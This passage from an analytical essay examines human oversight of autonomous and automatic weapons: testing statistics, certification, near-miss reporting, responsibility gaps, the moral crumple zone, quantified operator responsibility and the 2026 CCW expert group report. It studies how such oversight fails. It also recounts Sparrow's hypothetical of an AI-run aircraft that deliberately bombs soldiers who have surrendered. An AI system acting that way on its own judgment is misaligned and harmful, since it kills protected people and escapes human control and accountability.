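When control is spread across many people, each may do their own part properly and assume that somebody else would catch a serious mistake. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls this the "many hands problem" but also sees it as an opportunity, because each person's involvement is a chance to build in human judgement. However, Trabucco does not claim that all the stages together add up to meaningful control.

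If three people check a target in turn and each independently catches half of all mistakes, one mistake in eight gets past all three. But if each relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only a fifth, about half get through, which is no better than one careful person working alone. The checks can also lose their independence because everyone relies on the same data, as with the faulty maps in the Belgrade embassy bombing.

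Both national schemes try to prevent this by naming people. JSP 936 requires an analysis of the tasks given to humans and machines to ensure that there is "no accountability gap", and the Australian policy makes a single officer accountable. This is useful, but the person accountable for a weapon may not be able to stop it from firing. The Australian examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. They can refuse to accept a badly tested system or insist on better training, but they won't be aboard a ship that is about to fire at an airliner.

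The British directive has a similar weakness for operators. It requires defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing problems with an AI system, and a system that behaves unacceptably must be withdrawn from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Neither requirement explicitly gives the operator authority to halt an engagement in progress. Because both countries' policies apply to AI, an older gun with fixed rules may fall outside them, although the person overseeing it faces the same problem.

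A ship's captain could help operators by writing a short list that names, for each decision in an engagement, the person who may stop it, the information and time they will have, and the person who takes over if they are unavailable. Where no one has enough time to stop a mistaken shot, the list should name the commander who accepted that risk in advance and can still refuse to allow automatic fire.

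## Approving a weapon when its human side is only partly understood

A commander who accepts the risk of automatic fire needs some idea of how large that risk is. By the time a weapon enters service, engineers have usually measured its radar, software and interceptors in detail, but they know much less about how people will supervise it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

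### What nobody knows at the start

A crew may go years without seeing the weapon label an airliner as a missile. Testers can stage this error, but the crew know they are in a test and expect something to go wrong. A two-week trial also cannot reproduce the sixth month of a quiet deployment, when the crew have seen thousands of labels, all of them correct.

Testing may also lag behind software updates. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that a supplier may develop the next version of a model before testers have finished with the last one. Even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

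Enemies adapt too, and their deception can make a crew's record misleading. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed to prevent the shot, but civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is reasonable but true only by luck, because the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

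Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which a person passes if they would have believed something different had the facts been different. A missile crew that has let fifty correct engagements go ahead hasn't shown that it passes, because nobody knows whether it would have stopped a wrong one.

### Testing the operator and machine together

A better machine can make for a worse team. Suppose a crew has learned to spot the false tracks that its old software creates from radar clutter. An update removes most of those but sometimes mistakes slow aircraft for drones, which the crew isn't looking for. With invented numbers:

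| In 10,000 tracks | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the machine | 10 | 5 |
| Mistakes the crew catches | 8 | 2 |
| Mistaken shots | 2 | 3 |

A test of the software alone would show that the update halved the errors, even though the number of mistaken shots rises by half. The think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

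Measuring the crew separately doesn't solve the problem either. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex system, and that current metrics don't show how well people and machines work together. A sailor might identify aircraft very well from raw radar data and still accept a wrong label from the software.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

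Suppose a crew and its weapon get through n independent trials without a mistaken shot. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p that would make a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
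| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A weapon that completes 300 trials without a failure could be one that never fails, but it could also be one that fails almost once in a hundred times. If it fails once during testing, the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent rises from about 300 to about 475.

Software can run 30,000 simulated trials overnight, but crews can't, and a crew that faces a staged mistake every day learns to expect one. If a navy has 50 crews and surprises each one four times a year, it gets 200 trials a year. At that rate, 300 trials take 18 months and 30,000 take 150 years.

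Testers can multiply the machine's error rate by the crews' miss rate only if the crews' trials use the kinds of mistakes the machine really makes. If 3,000 trials show that the machine makes a mistake on fewer than one in 1,000 tracks, and 30 trials show that crews miss fewer than one mistake in ten, multiplying the two gives a rate of uncaught mistakes below 1 in 10,000, though confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90 per cent. But a descending aircraft with a broken transponder may fool both the software and the crew. If crews miss eight in ten of such mistakes, the combined rate could be eight times higher than calculated. And if the machine has just completed 3,000 trials without a mistake, the testers have no real mistakes to show the crews and have to invent some.

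The trials are also rarely independent or representative. Three hundred runs against the same decoy on a clear day are closer to one trial than to 300. According to the guidebook, weather, terrain, other traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces can easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers can choose a varied sample, but the calculation applies only to the range of conditions they sample from, and an enemy will look for conditions outside that range.

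### Approval step by step

Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes that people often lump together as "review". Legal review, which has been policy since 1974, determines whether the weapon has any lawful use. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials check autonomous weapons against policy before development and again before fielding. Testing establishes what the weapon can do. A careful approval of the base's drone defence described earlier might go as follows.

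The lawyers review the system first. They should stop the process if the system cannot distinguish drones from other aircraft under any limits the base could realistically set, or if the manufacturer won't supply the data they need to judge this. If they approve the system because an operator can stop it, they should make that ability an explicit condition of approval, so that the legal review reopens if a later test shows that operators can't stop it in time.

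The next step is to test the weapon with real operators. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what a system does, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also requires test data that the developers have never seen. The base could run the same simulated nights with the software alone, with an operator who can veto, and with an operator who must approve each shot. If the veto prevents hardly any of the software's mistaken shots, the base can't count it as a safeguard, and approval should stop unless the system is safe enough without the veto. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are still immature. A weapon that depends on either would reach this step without an established test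 method.

The results then go into a written safety argument, which engineers call an assurance case. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the system will not fire at friendly aircraft", into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The controller reports every friendly aircraft within 15 km | Three months of flight records | A diverted helicopter is talking to a different controller |
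| The operator stops mistaken shots in time | Operators stopped 51 of 60 in surprise tests | All the tests took place early in a shift |
| The software behaves as it did in testing | The version number matches | The manufacturer has since changed the display |

Approval should stop if the main claim depends on a smaller one with a defeater that nobody can answer. The guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. People can also write such an argument as a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, after its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

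If the argument holds, the base can begin limited use. The guidebook recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as people earn qualifications in stages. The drone defence might first run without being able to fire, while engineers record what it would have shot at. At 200 harmless tracks a day, it would pass 30,000 in five months, though many would be the same scheduled flights. This is an easy way to test the software, but engineers would learn little about the operators, because no real shot would depend on their veto. The next stage could be consent mode, followed by veto mode for two hours a night in a narrow sector. Before each stage, the base could rehearse the planned limits in simulation, a use that the preface to Williams and Scharre's NATO volume also describes. If the system would have fired at even one friendly aircraft, it should not advance until somebody has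 explained why.

The Department of Defense's manual calls for monitoring a system in use to detect when incoming data drift from the software's training data. It also calls for ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The base should monitor its operators as well. If they stop overriding the machine altogether, it may have become very accurate, or they may have stopped checking. The base can find out which by showing operators wrong labels in a simulator, and it should return to consent mode if they miss the errors.

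Finally, the approval needs conditions for withdrawing it, agreed while nobody is under attack. These might include a shot at a friendly aircraft, two near misses in a month, a new enemy decoy, or an update that no crew has tested. The guidebook suggests separating critical from noncritical software so that testers can check changes to the noncritical part more quickly. But engineers might class a change to the screen layout as noncritical even though it affects what the operator notices.

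Wood and Hamilton want review to run alongside development, with legal and operational advisers working inside defence firms. This should catch some problems before they become expensive to fix. But it can't do much to speed up the slowest part of review, because crews need time to get used to each new version before anyone can test how they then behave.

### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising each shot

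The engineer Mary Cummings argues in Technology and Society that the debate should shift from meaningful human control to "meaningful human certification". In her view, human control is most meaningful when people decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. Separately, engineers and the armed forces certify that the weapon can identify such targets, respond to changing events and follow the rules of engagement better than people could in similar circumstances. They would have to prove this through objective, rigorous testing against international standards that do not yet exist. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the test for fixed, well-mapped targets. She believes that if a weapon someday met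 it for moving targets too, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

In 2019 she thought machine-learning systems were nowhere near this standard. Her article shows a program misidentifying a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they appear at unusual angles, as vehicles often do on a battlefield. Cummings also acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test these systems for possible errors, so nobody could yet show that a machine-learning weapon met her strict condition. Image recognition has improved since then, but the Department of Defense's guidebook still warns that a system with such components may perform unpredictably in untested situations.

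The main objection is that certification cannot replace judgement about a particular attack. It can show how often a weapon recognises a tank, but not whether destroying a tank next to a clinic is worth the likely harm to civilians, which depends on what the tank is doing and who is nearby at the time. Roff and Moyes therefore want human legal judgement over each attack, and Boulanin and colleagues don't accept decisions made during design as a substitute.

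Cummings partly answers this objection, because her first layer is a judgement about a particular target. She also argues that last-minute control is weaker than it looks, since a pilot about to release a weapon is busy flying and trying not to get shot down. But the person who certified the target can't know that a family has since moved into the building. Where the target's surroundings may change, somebody still needs to check them close to the time of the attack.

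Her criteria are for offensive weapons, but the argument is stronger for missile defence, where the target's status won't change and the main danger is misidentification. A good certification would measure the risk of misidentification, and it would have to include the crew, because they can prevent a mistaken shot or cause one.

### Learning from near misses

If operators catch nine out of ten of a weapon's mistakes, there will be, on average, nine near misses for every mistaken shot. An armed force will usually learn about a problem before anybody dies if it collects reports of these near misses, but not if it investigates only accidents.

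A useful report leads to changes. If an operator at the base stops a shot at a diverted helicopter, the commander can extend the shutdown rule to flights handled by other controllers. Instructors can add the recorded track to the simulator, and engineers can correct the false claim in the safety argument. Other bases with the same system need the report too. A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean the weapon is getting worse, because people also report more when they trust that they won't be punished.

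In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The crash led the US aviation regulator and NASA to set up a confidential system in 1976 for pilots, controllers and others to report problems. NASA runs it, removes the names and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes.

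Armed forces publish much less than they record. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers must document unexpected outcomes and behaviour, but the manual does not set up a public reporting system like NASA's. The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg about a year after the shootdown, but the public knows about the close calls with Patriot mostly through anecdotes.

Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy here, because an enemy could exploit a list of tracks that fool a missile defence system. But they could share the details with allies, who have a strong interest in them, as the loss of the Tornado showed. They could publish only the number of cancelled engagements and near misses, which would at least let outsiders see whether they were recording these events.

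### Withholding a weapon or fielding it within narrow limits

One argument for fielding a weapon despite these gaps is that every month of testing leaves people exposed at bases without adequate defence against drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a memo of 5 November 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

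Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because an official who refuses a weapon seldom has to answer for the people it might have saved. But that harm varies a lot. The memo follows a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, which Vincent links to fears of surveillance and reconnaissance. Waiting another month to shoot down a drone that takes photographs is much less dangerous than waiting while armed drones attack, and the sky over a base at home probably has more civilian aircraft. Officials should therefore also record what remains untested each time they approve a weapon.

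People who would withhold the weapon can reply that narrow limits tend to widen. Armed forces adapt weapons to new uses, often for good reasons. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Patriot's automatic mode went from forbidden to routine in less than twenty years. Permissions that expire and limits that an operator can't change make such changes less likely, but a commander under attack will press for exceptions.

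Limits on use can make up for weak test results. Suppose the drone defence would save 30 lives a year at the base, and a mistaken shot at a helicopter would kill five people. The system saves more lives than it takes if it makes fewer than six such mistakes a year. Three hundred clean trials put its error rate below about 1 per cent of harmless aircraft. If 2,000 harmless aircraft fly through its sector each year while it is on, there could still be up to 20 mistaken shots, so the tests can't justify using it. If tighter limits reduce the number of aircraft to 100, the worst case is about one mistaken shot a year.

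Veto mode also has to be compared with the best alternative. If the same system in consent mode would save 25 of the 30 people, veto mode saves only five more, and one mistaken shot would cancel that gain. Counting lives this way also gives them all equal weight, even though the people in the helicopter never agreed to the risk.

A reasonable rule is to judge the weapon as if the operator will never catch a mistake. If it would still be acceptable within its limits, uncertainty about the operator's veto is not a good reason to leave people undefended. If it is acceptable only because somebody is supposed to stop bad shots, the armed force should withhold automatic fire until tests show that crews do stop them. Even this rule can be too generous, because operators can also cause mistaken shots, as when a person gave the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18. The tests therefore need to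 count those shots too.

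## How far the overseer is responsible

If an armed force approves a weapon on the assumption that its operator will never catch a mistake, it can hardly blame the operator for missing one. But armed forces often count the operator's veto as a safeguard. If they do and the weapon kills the wrong people, investigators will ask why the operator didn't stop it.

"Responsible" can mean several things. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties a person has been given, from *causal responsibility*, how much that person influenced the outcome. Legal liability and moral blame are two further meanings. An overseer with three seconds to veto a shot has a duty to stop mistaken ones but may have almost no influence on the outcome.

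### The responsibility gap

People have usually held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this practice fails for learning machines, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict the machines' behaviour. If blame requires knowledge and control, no one can be blamed when no one had enough of either. Society could avoid this gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considered that unrealistic.

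In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine is working properly and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds no satisfactory person to charge here. The more the decision was the machine's own, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the commander who sent it, yet it is hard to see how a machine could be held responsible.

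Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. If nobody can, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

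This argument concerns machines that form and revise their own goals. Sparrow says that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A Phalanx gun follows fixed rules, so its designers and captain can predict fairly well what it will do. Responsibility for a mistake is still difficult to assign, because the person who had a few seconds to stop it is not one of the people who could have foreseen it.

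### Commanders, designers and states

A captain can know that a gun will sometimes mistake an aircraft for a missile, though not which aircraft. It is therefore fair to blame a captain who runs that risk without good reason, even though nobody could have foreseen the particular death. The tracing condition requires such a person. The blame shifts if the captain relied on misleading test results, or if the manufacturer changed the software without telling anyone.

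Shany and Shereshevsky list other replies from legal scholars. Magdalena Pacholska argues that states are responsible for what their autonomous weapons do. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack discuss the responsibility of developers. Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", a form of civil liability for harm in war.

A state can pay compensation even if no individual deserves blame. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air flight 655, without accepting legal liability. Such a payment is more than many victims of war receive, but it doesn't give families the explanation Sparrow thinks they are owed.

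Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, judge a weapon by whether it redistributes risk fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. This is a useful correction, because a gun that protects a ship by endangering airline passengers may be unfair to them even if the captain accepts all the blame. But their test is mainly for deciding whether to use a weapon, and it gives an inquiry no standard for judging the operator afterwards.

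### What the criminal law requires

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, military commanders are accountable for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them, as Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, also requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, about the crimes.

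Command responsibility is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. An operator can commit a crime, but usually hasn't. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if a person intentionally directs the attack at them, and an operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile doesn't do that.

A captain who oversees an autonomous gun is rarely guilty of a war crime when an engagement goes wrong. Under the Rome Statute, knowing about a consequence generally means being aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A captain who knows that one engagement in a thousand goes wrong isn't aware that the next one will. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which might cover a captain who left a gun on automatic beneath a busy air route. Human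 Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) finds a lack of accountability under both direct and command responsibility.

Criminal courts seldom punish people for mistaken shots, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. After the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, the US Air Force court-martialled only one officer, who had been supervising controllers aboard a radar plane and had not fired anything, and the court acquitted him. Much of the gap in criminal liability is therefore older than autonomous weapons. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence centre in Honolulu, argues more broadly that artificial intelligence continues a long trend of distancing soldiers from the harm they cause, without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs it.

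An overseer is more likely to be reprimanded or removed from their post than to go to prison. Reprimand and removal don't require proof of intent, so they can easily fall on someone who had little influence over the weapon.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

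One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from another tank and wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water. They then shut off pumps that were cooling it. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. The presidential commission acknowledged wider problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

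Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted badly and stalled the plane. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

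The same reasoning could apply to a weapon whose operator can veto its shots. Suppose it was approved on the basis that the operator can stop a mistaken shot within three seconds. If the weapon gives the operator those three seconds and then shoots down an airliner, only the operator has failed to perform as specified.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

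The operators in all three cases made real mistakes, and Elish argues only that they received too much of the blame. Operators do not always receive too much blame. When software faults in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

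### Why a short veto attracts blame

Experiments suggest that people expect a lot from someone who is nominally in charge. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story about a car that suddenly asks its driver to take over, and then crashes. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility an estimated 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer as a result.

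Supervision may even draw blame away from other people. In an experiment reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered the supervisor of a supervised machine more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They considered everyone else who might be liable less responsible and less deserving of punishment when the machine was supervised. A navy that adds an overseer to an automatic gun might therefore reduce the blame on the gun's designers without making the gun safer.

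People sometimes consider how much control somebody had when they judge responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used stories about a legal decision and found that ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role grew. The stories described how much authority the person had, but with a weapon, the public may learn only that a trained operator was watching and had a stop button.

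An overseer can also be blamed for stopping a weapon. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike, which risked a terrorist attack, than for launching it, which risked a child's life. They blamed artificial agents similarly for either choice.

Military inquiries have reached different conclusions about whether overseers were at fault. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director for not aborting the shot at the F/A-18, but the American investigation of the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew.

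### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer try to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. Their measure uses *entropy*, which describes how uncertain an outcome is before you know it. For two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. If the coin always lands heads, the entropy is 0. If it lands heads 95 per cent of the time, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, because you can usually guess the result.

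The operator's share is the uncertainty left in the final action once you know the machine's information, divided by the total uncertainty in that action:

share = H(action, given the machine's information) ÷ H(action)

Suppose "engage" and "hold" are equally common, so the total uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. If the operator departs from the machine's advice at random 5 per cent of the time, knowing the advice still leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the operator's share of responsibility is 29 per cent.

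| How often the operator departs from the advice | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50%, as if tossing a coin | 100% |

The operator's 29 per cent share is larger than the 5 per cent rate at which the operator departs from the machine's advice, because those departures can't be predicted from that advice. The share is not the percentage of engagements that the operator decided.

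In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the operator can also fire at something the machine classifies as harmless. Under that assumption, and ignoring time, consent and veto modes can give the operator the same share of responsibility. An overseer who can only stop shots has less influence. If they block 5 per cent of the machine's "engage" decisions, their share falls from 29 to about 14 per cent.

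The model can also predict the share of responsibility held by an ideal operator, who combines the machine's advice perfectly with their own observations. This share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. The model does not account for time, but an operator with three seconds to veto can observe very little independently, so such a short window should push the share towards zero.

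The operator's predicted share of responsibility can rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the operator and the designers value outcomes very differently, even if the machine is three times as good as the operator. For example, an operator who is much more worried than the designers about hitting an airliner should rely less on a system that is too ready to fire.

### How well the predictions held up

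*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested these predictions, with 60 students in the first and 30 in the second. The students had to spot defective factory items, shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, and a red or green light showed whether a computer had classified the item as defective.

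| Experiment | Student's own accuracy | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| First | Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| First | High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| First | High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Low | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Low | Accurate, but much readier to call items defective | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranked the six conditions well. It was much worse at predicting the size of the share when students with low accuracy used an accurate computer, which is the condition most like an overseer's. The measured share in that condition was more than three times the prediction. The students overestimated their own ability and overruled the computer too often. In the first experiment, they would have done better by just following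 the light.

The students also saw each rectangle for 30 seconds, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The experiments are fair evidence that the model describes simple aided decisions, but they don't show that it would predict what a missile crew does under attack.

### What a share can't show about blame

The operator's share of responsibility rises with careless disagreement and falls with well-founded agreement. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent. The share is zero for an operator who carefully checks every track, finds the machine right each time and lets it fire, and also for one who is asleep.

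An overseer's small share of influence over an outcome is not an excuse by itself, because an overseer who was asleep had no influence but could have had some. The share an ideal operator would have had is a better guide. If even a perfect operator could have added almost nothing, it is unfair to expect more from a real one. Douer and Meyer hope that such figures will protect people from "unjustified legal liability", and this seems to be their best use. Officials could calculate the ideal operator's share before fielding a weapon and, if it is close to zero, stop describing the operator as a safeguard.

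The machine can't be blamed for the share of responsibility that the operator doesn't bear. Designers chose when the software would recommend firing, and a captain chose the mode. A low share for the operator is a reason to investigate the designers' and captain's decisions.

### Judging a single engagement

An average over many decisions is of little help in judging whether one particular shot was the operator's fault. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two further measures for single events. One estimates how much the person's own observations, rather than the machine's output, should have shaped their belief. The other measures how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time.

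Their numerical example applies easily to missile defence. Suppose one track in five is hostile, and the machine labels a track "hostile". The probability that the track is hostile is 72 per cent based on that label and the machine's known error rates, but 1 per cent based on the operator's own observation alone. Combining the two properly gives 8 per cent, so the operator holds fire, but the track turns out to be a missile.

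In this example, the operator's observation accounts for 79 per cent of the combined judgement, and holding fire gets the highest reasonableness score, 1. The decision was right, though such decisions will turn out badly 8 per cent of the time. An inquiry that looked only at the damage might conclude that the operator had ignored a correct warning.

The reasonableness score uses exponentials to compare the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one, so it depends on the units of value. An action that is 1 point worse than the best scores 0.37. If the inquiry multiplies all the values by ten, the same action scores almost zero. Reporting the probabilities and the expected values themselves is safer. The inquiry should also use the penalties that commanders assigned to each kind of mistake beforehand. Otherwise, it could choose penalties that make the operator look guilty.

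Cases where the overseer had a veto but did not use it are harder to classify. Douer and Meyer treat the human contribution as zero when a system decides and acts entirely by itself, as when a car brakes automatically. An overseer who had time to judge the shot and let it go ahead made a choice that an inquiry can assess, but if there was no time to judge it, the machine made the decision.

### Agency spread over many people and systems

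In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) doubts that anyone can neatly separate the human's part in a decision from the machine's. Bode describes the ability to choose and act as *distributed*, meaning that it arises from the interaction between people and machines. A military decision may involve networks of many people and machines. The people who prepared the data and designed the display have already shaped what the operator can choose. Bode warns that the person in the loop may still look like the key moral decision-maker, and refers to Elish's crumple zone.

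In a ship's defence, the operator acts on a label from software, in a mode the captain chose, using rules written before the voyage. Bode advises armed forces to map where people and machines influence decisions, and then judge where the machine's influence is a problem.

A designer who hid a fault and a captain who ignored a warning can both be fully to blame for the same death, each for their own decision, because one person's blame doesn't shrink when others are also to blame. Oxford Political Review concludes from a similar division of decisions that no single actor can definitively be held responsible, but that doesn't follow. The operator may also be to blame, but only for what they could reasonably have noticed and done in the time available.

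### The records an inquiry needs

To judge the operator fairly, investigators need to reconstruct what that person knew and could do, and also to look beyond the console.

| What the inquiry has to establish | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| What the operator could see and hear | A replay of the actual display and alarms, as well as the sensor data |
| How long the operator had | Synchronised times for detection, the label, any alert, the last chance to stop and the shot |
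| What the operator could do | The mode, the rules switched on, the orders in force and what the stop control would have done |
| How far to trust the label | The machine's error rates, how common hostile tracks were, and which faults the crew knew about |
| What the operator tried to do | Button presses and voice recordings |
| Whether the operator was fit and prepared | Hours on watch, workload and training |
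| Who accepted the risk | Test results, warnings, software changes and signed approvals |

Any accountability clause that states agree on at the UN will depend on records like these. Investigators can easily overlook the records in the last row because they may be years old and belong to a manufacturer or a distant headquarters. If investigators collect only the console data, they are likely to miss mistakes made by anyone other than the operator.

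If the operator didn't press the stop button, even a complete console log will look the same whether they agreed with the shot, were still deciding or never noticed it. Investigators should therefore interview the operator promptly, if possible before the operator learns what the weapon hit.

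## What states have agreed and what they require

No treaty yet requires armed forces to keep such records or to give an operator a set number of seconds to stop a shot. The closest thing to an international agreement on autonomous weapons is a non-binding report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted on 4 September 2026. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could have blocked it.

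A rule matters to an overseer if it would give a missile-defence crew more time, information, training or authority. Other rules can still be worth having, for example a ban on weapons that target people, which would do little for a crew that shoots at missiles.

### Which weapons the report covers

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, examines paragraph 25 of the report. That paragraph describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

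According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A destroyer would therefore seem to count even in Auto SM mode, where a person must approve each shot, because the same ship can switch to Auto-Special. A Phalanx probably counts too, because it could kill the crew of an aircraft, even though it kills nobody when it hits a missile.

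This description is broader than one that applies only while a weapon is in an autonomous mode. It still applies if a navy promises to leave automatic fire off, but it includes no guidance on when a captain should turn automatic fire on.

The report covers components "operating together" with the weapon, while earlier drafts covered only those "functionally integrated" with it. The Chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari doubts this, because sensors and software in a network can work with a weapon without being designed as part of it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, must review the legality of new weapons, and Sari thinks the wider wording might extend that review to such components. This could help crews like that of the USS Gettysburg. A failed link to other ships and aircraft helped mislead that crew, and a review of the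 ship's missiles alone would not have covered the link.

### What delegates took out

The Chair had revised a working draft, the "rolling text", since 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more demanding than the final report in several ways:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", suited to the context | "Control and human judgement" |
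| Unforeseeable effects | Nobody may use a weapon whose effects in attack they can't anticipate and limit as the law requires | Removed |
| Number of engagements | States should limit how many the weapon can carry out by itself | Removed |
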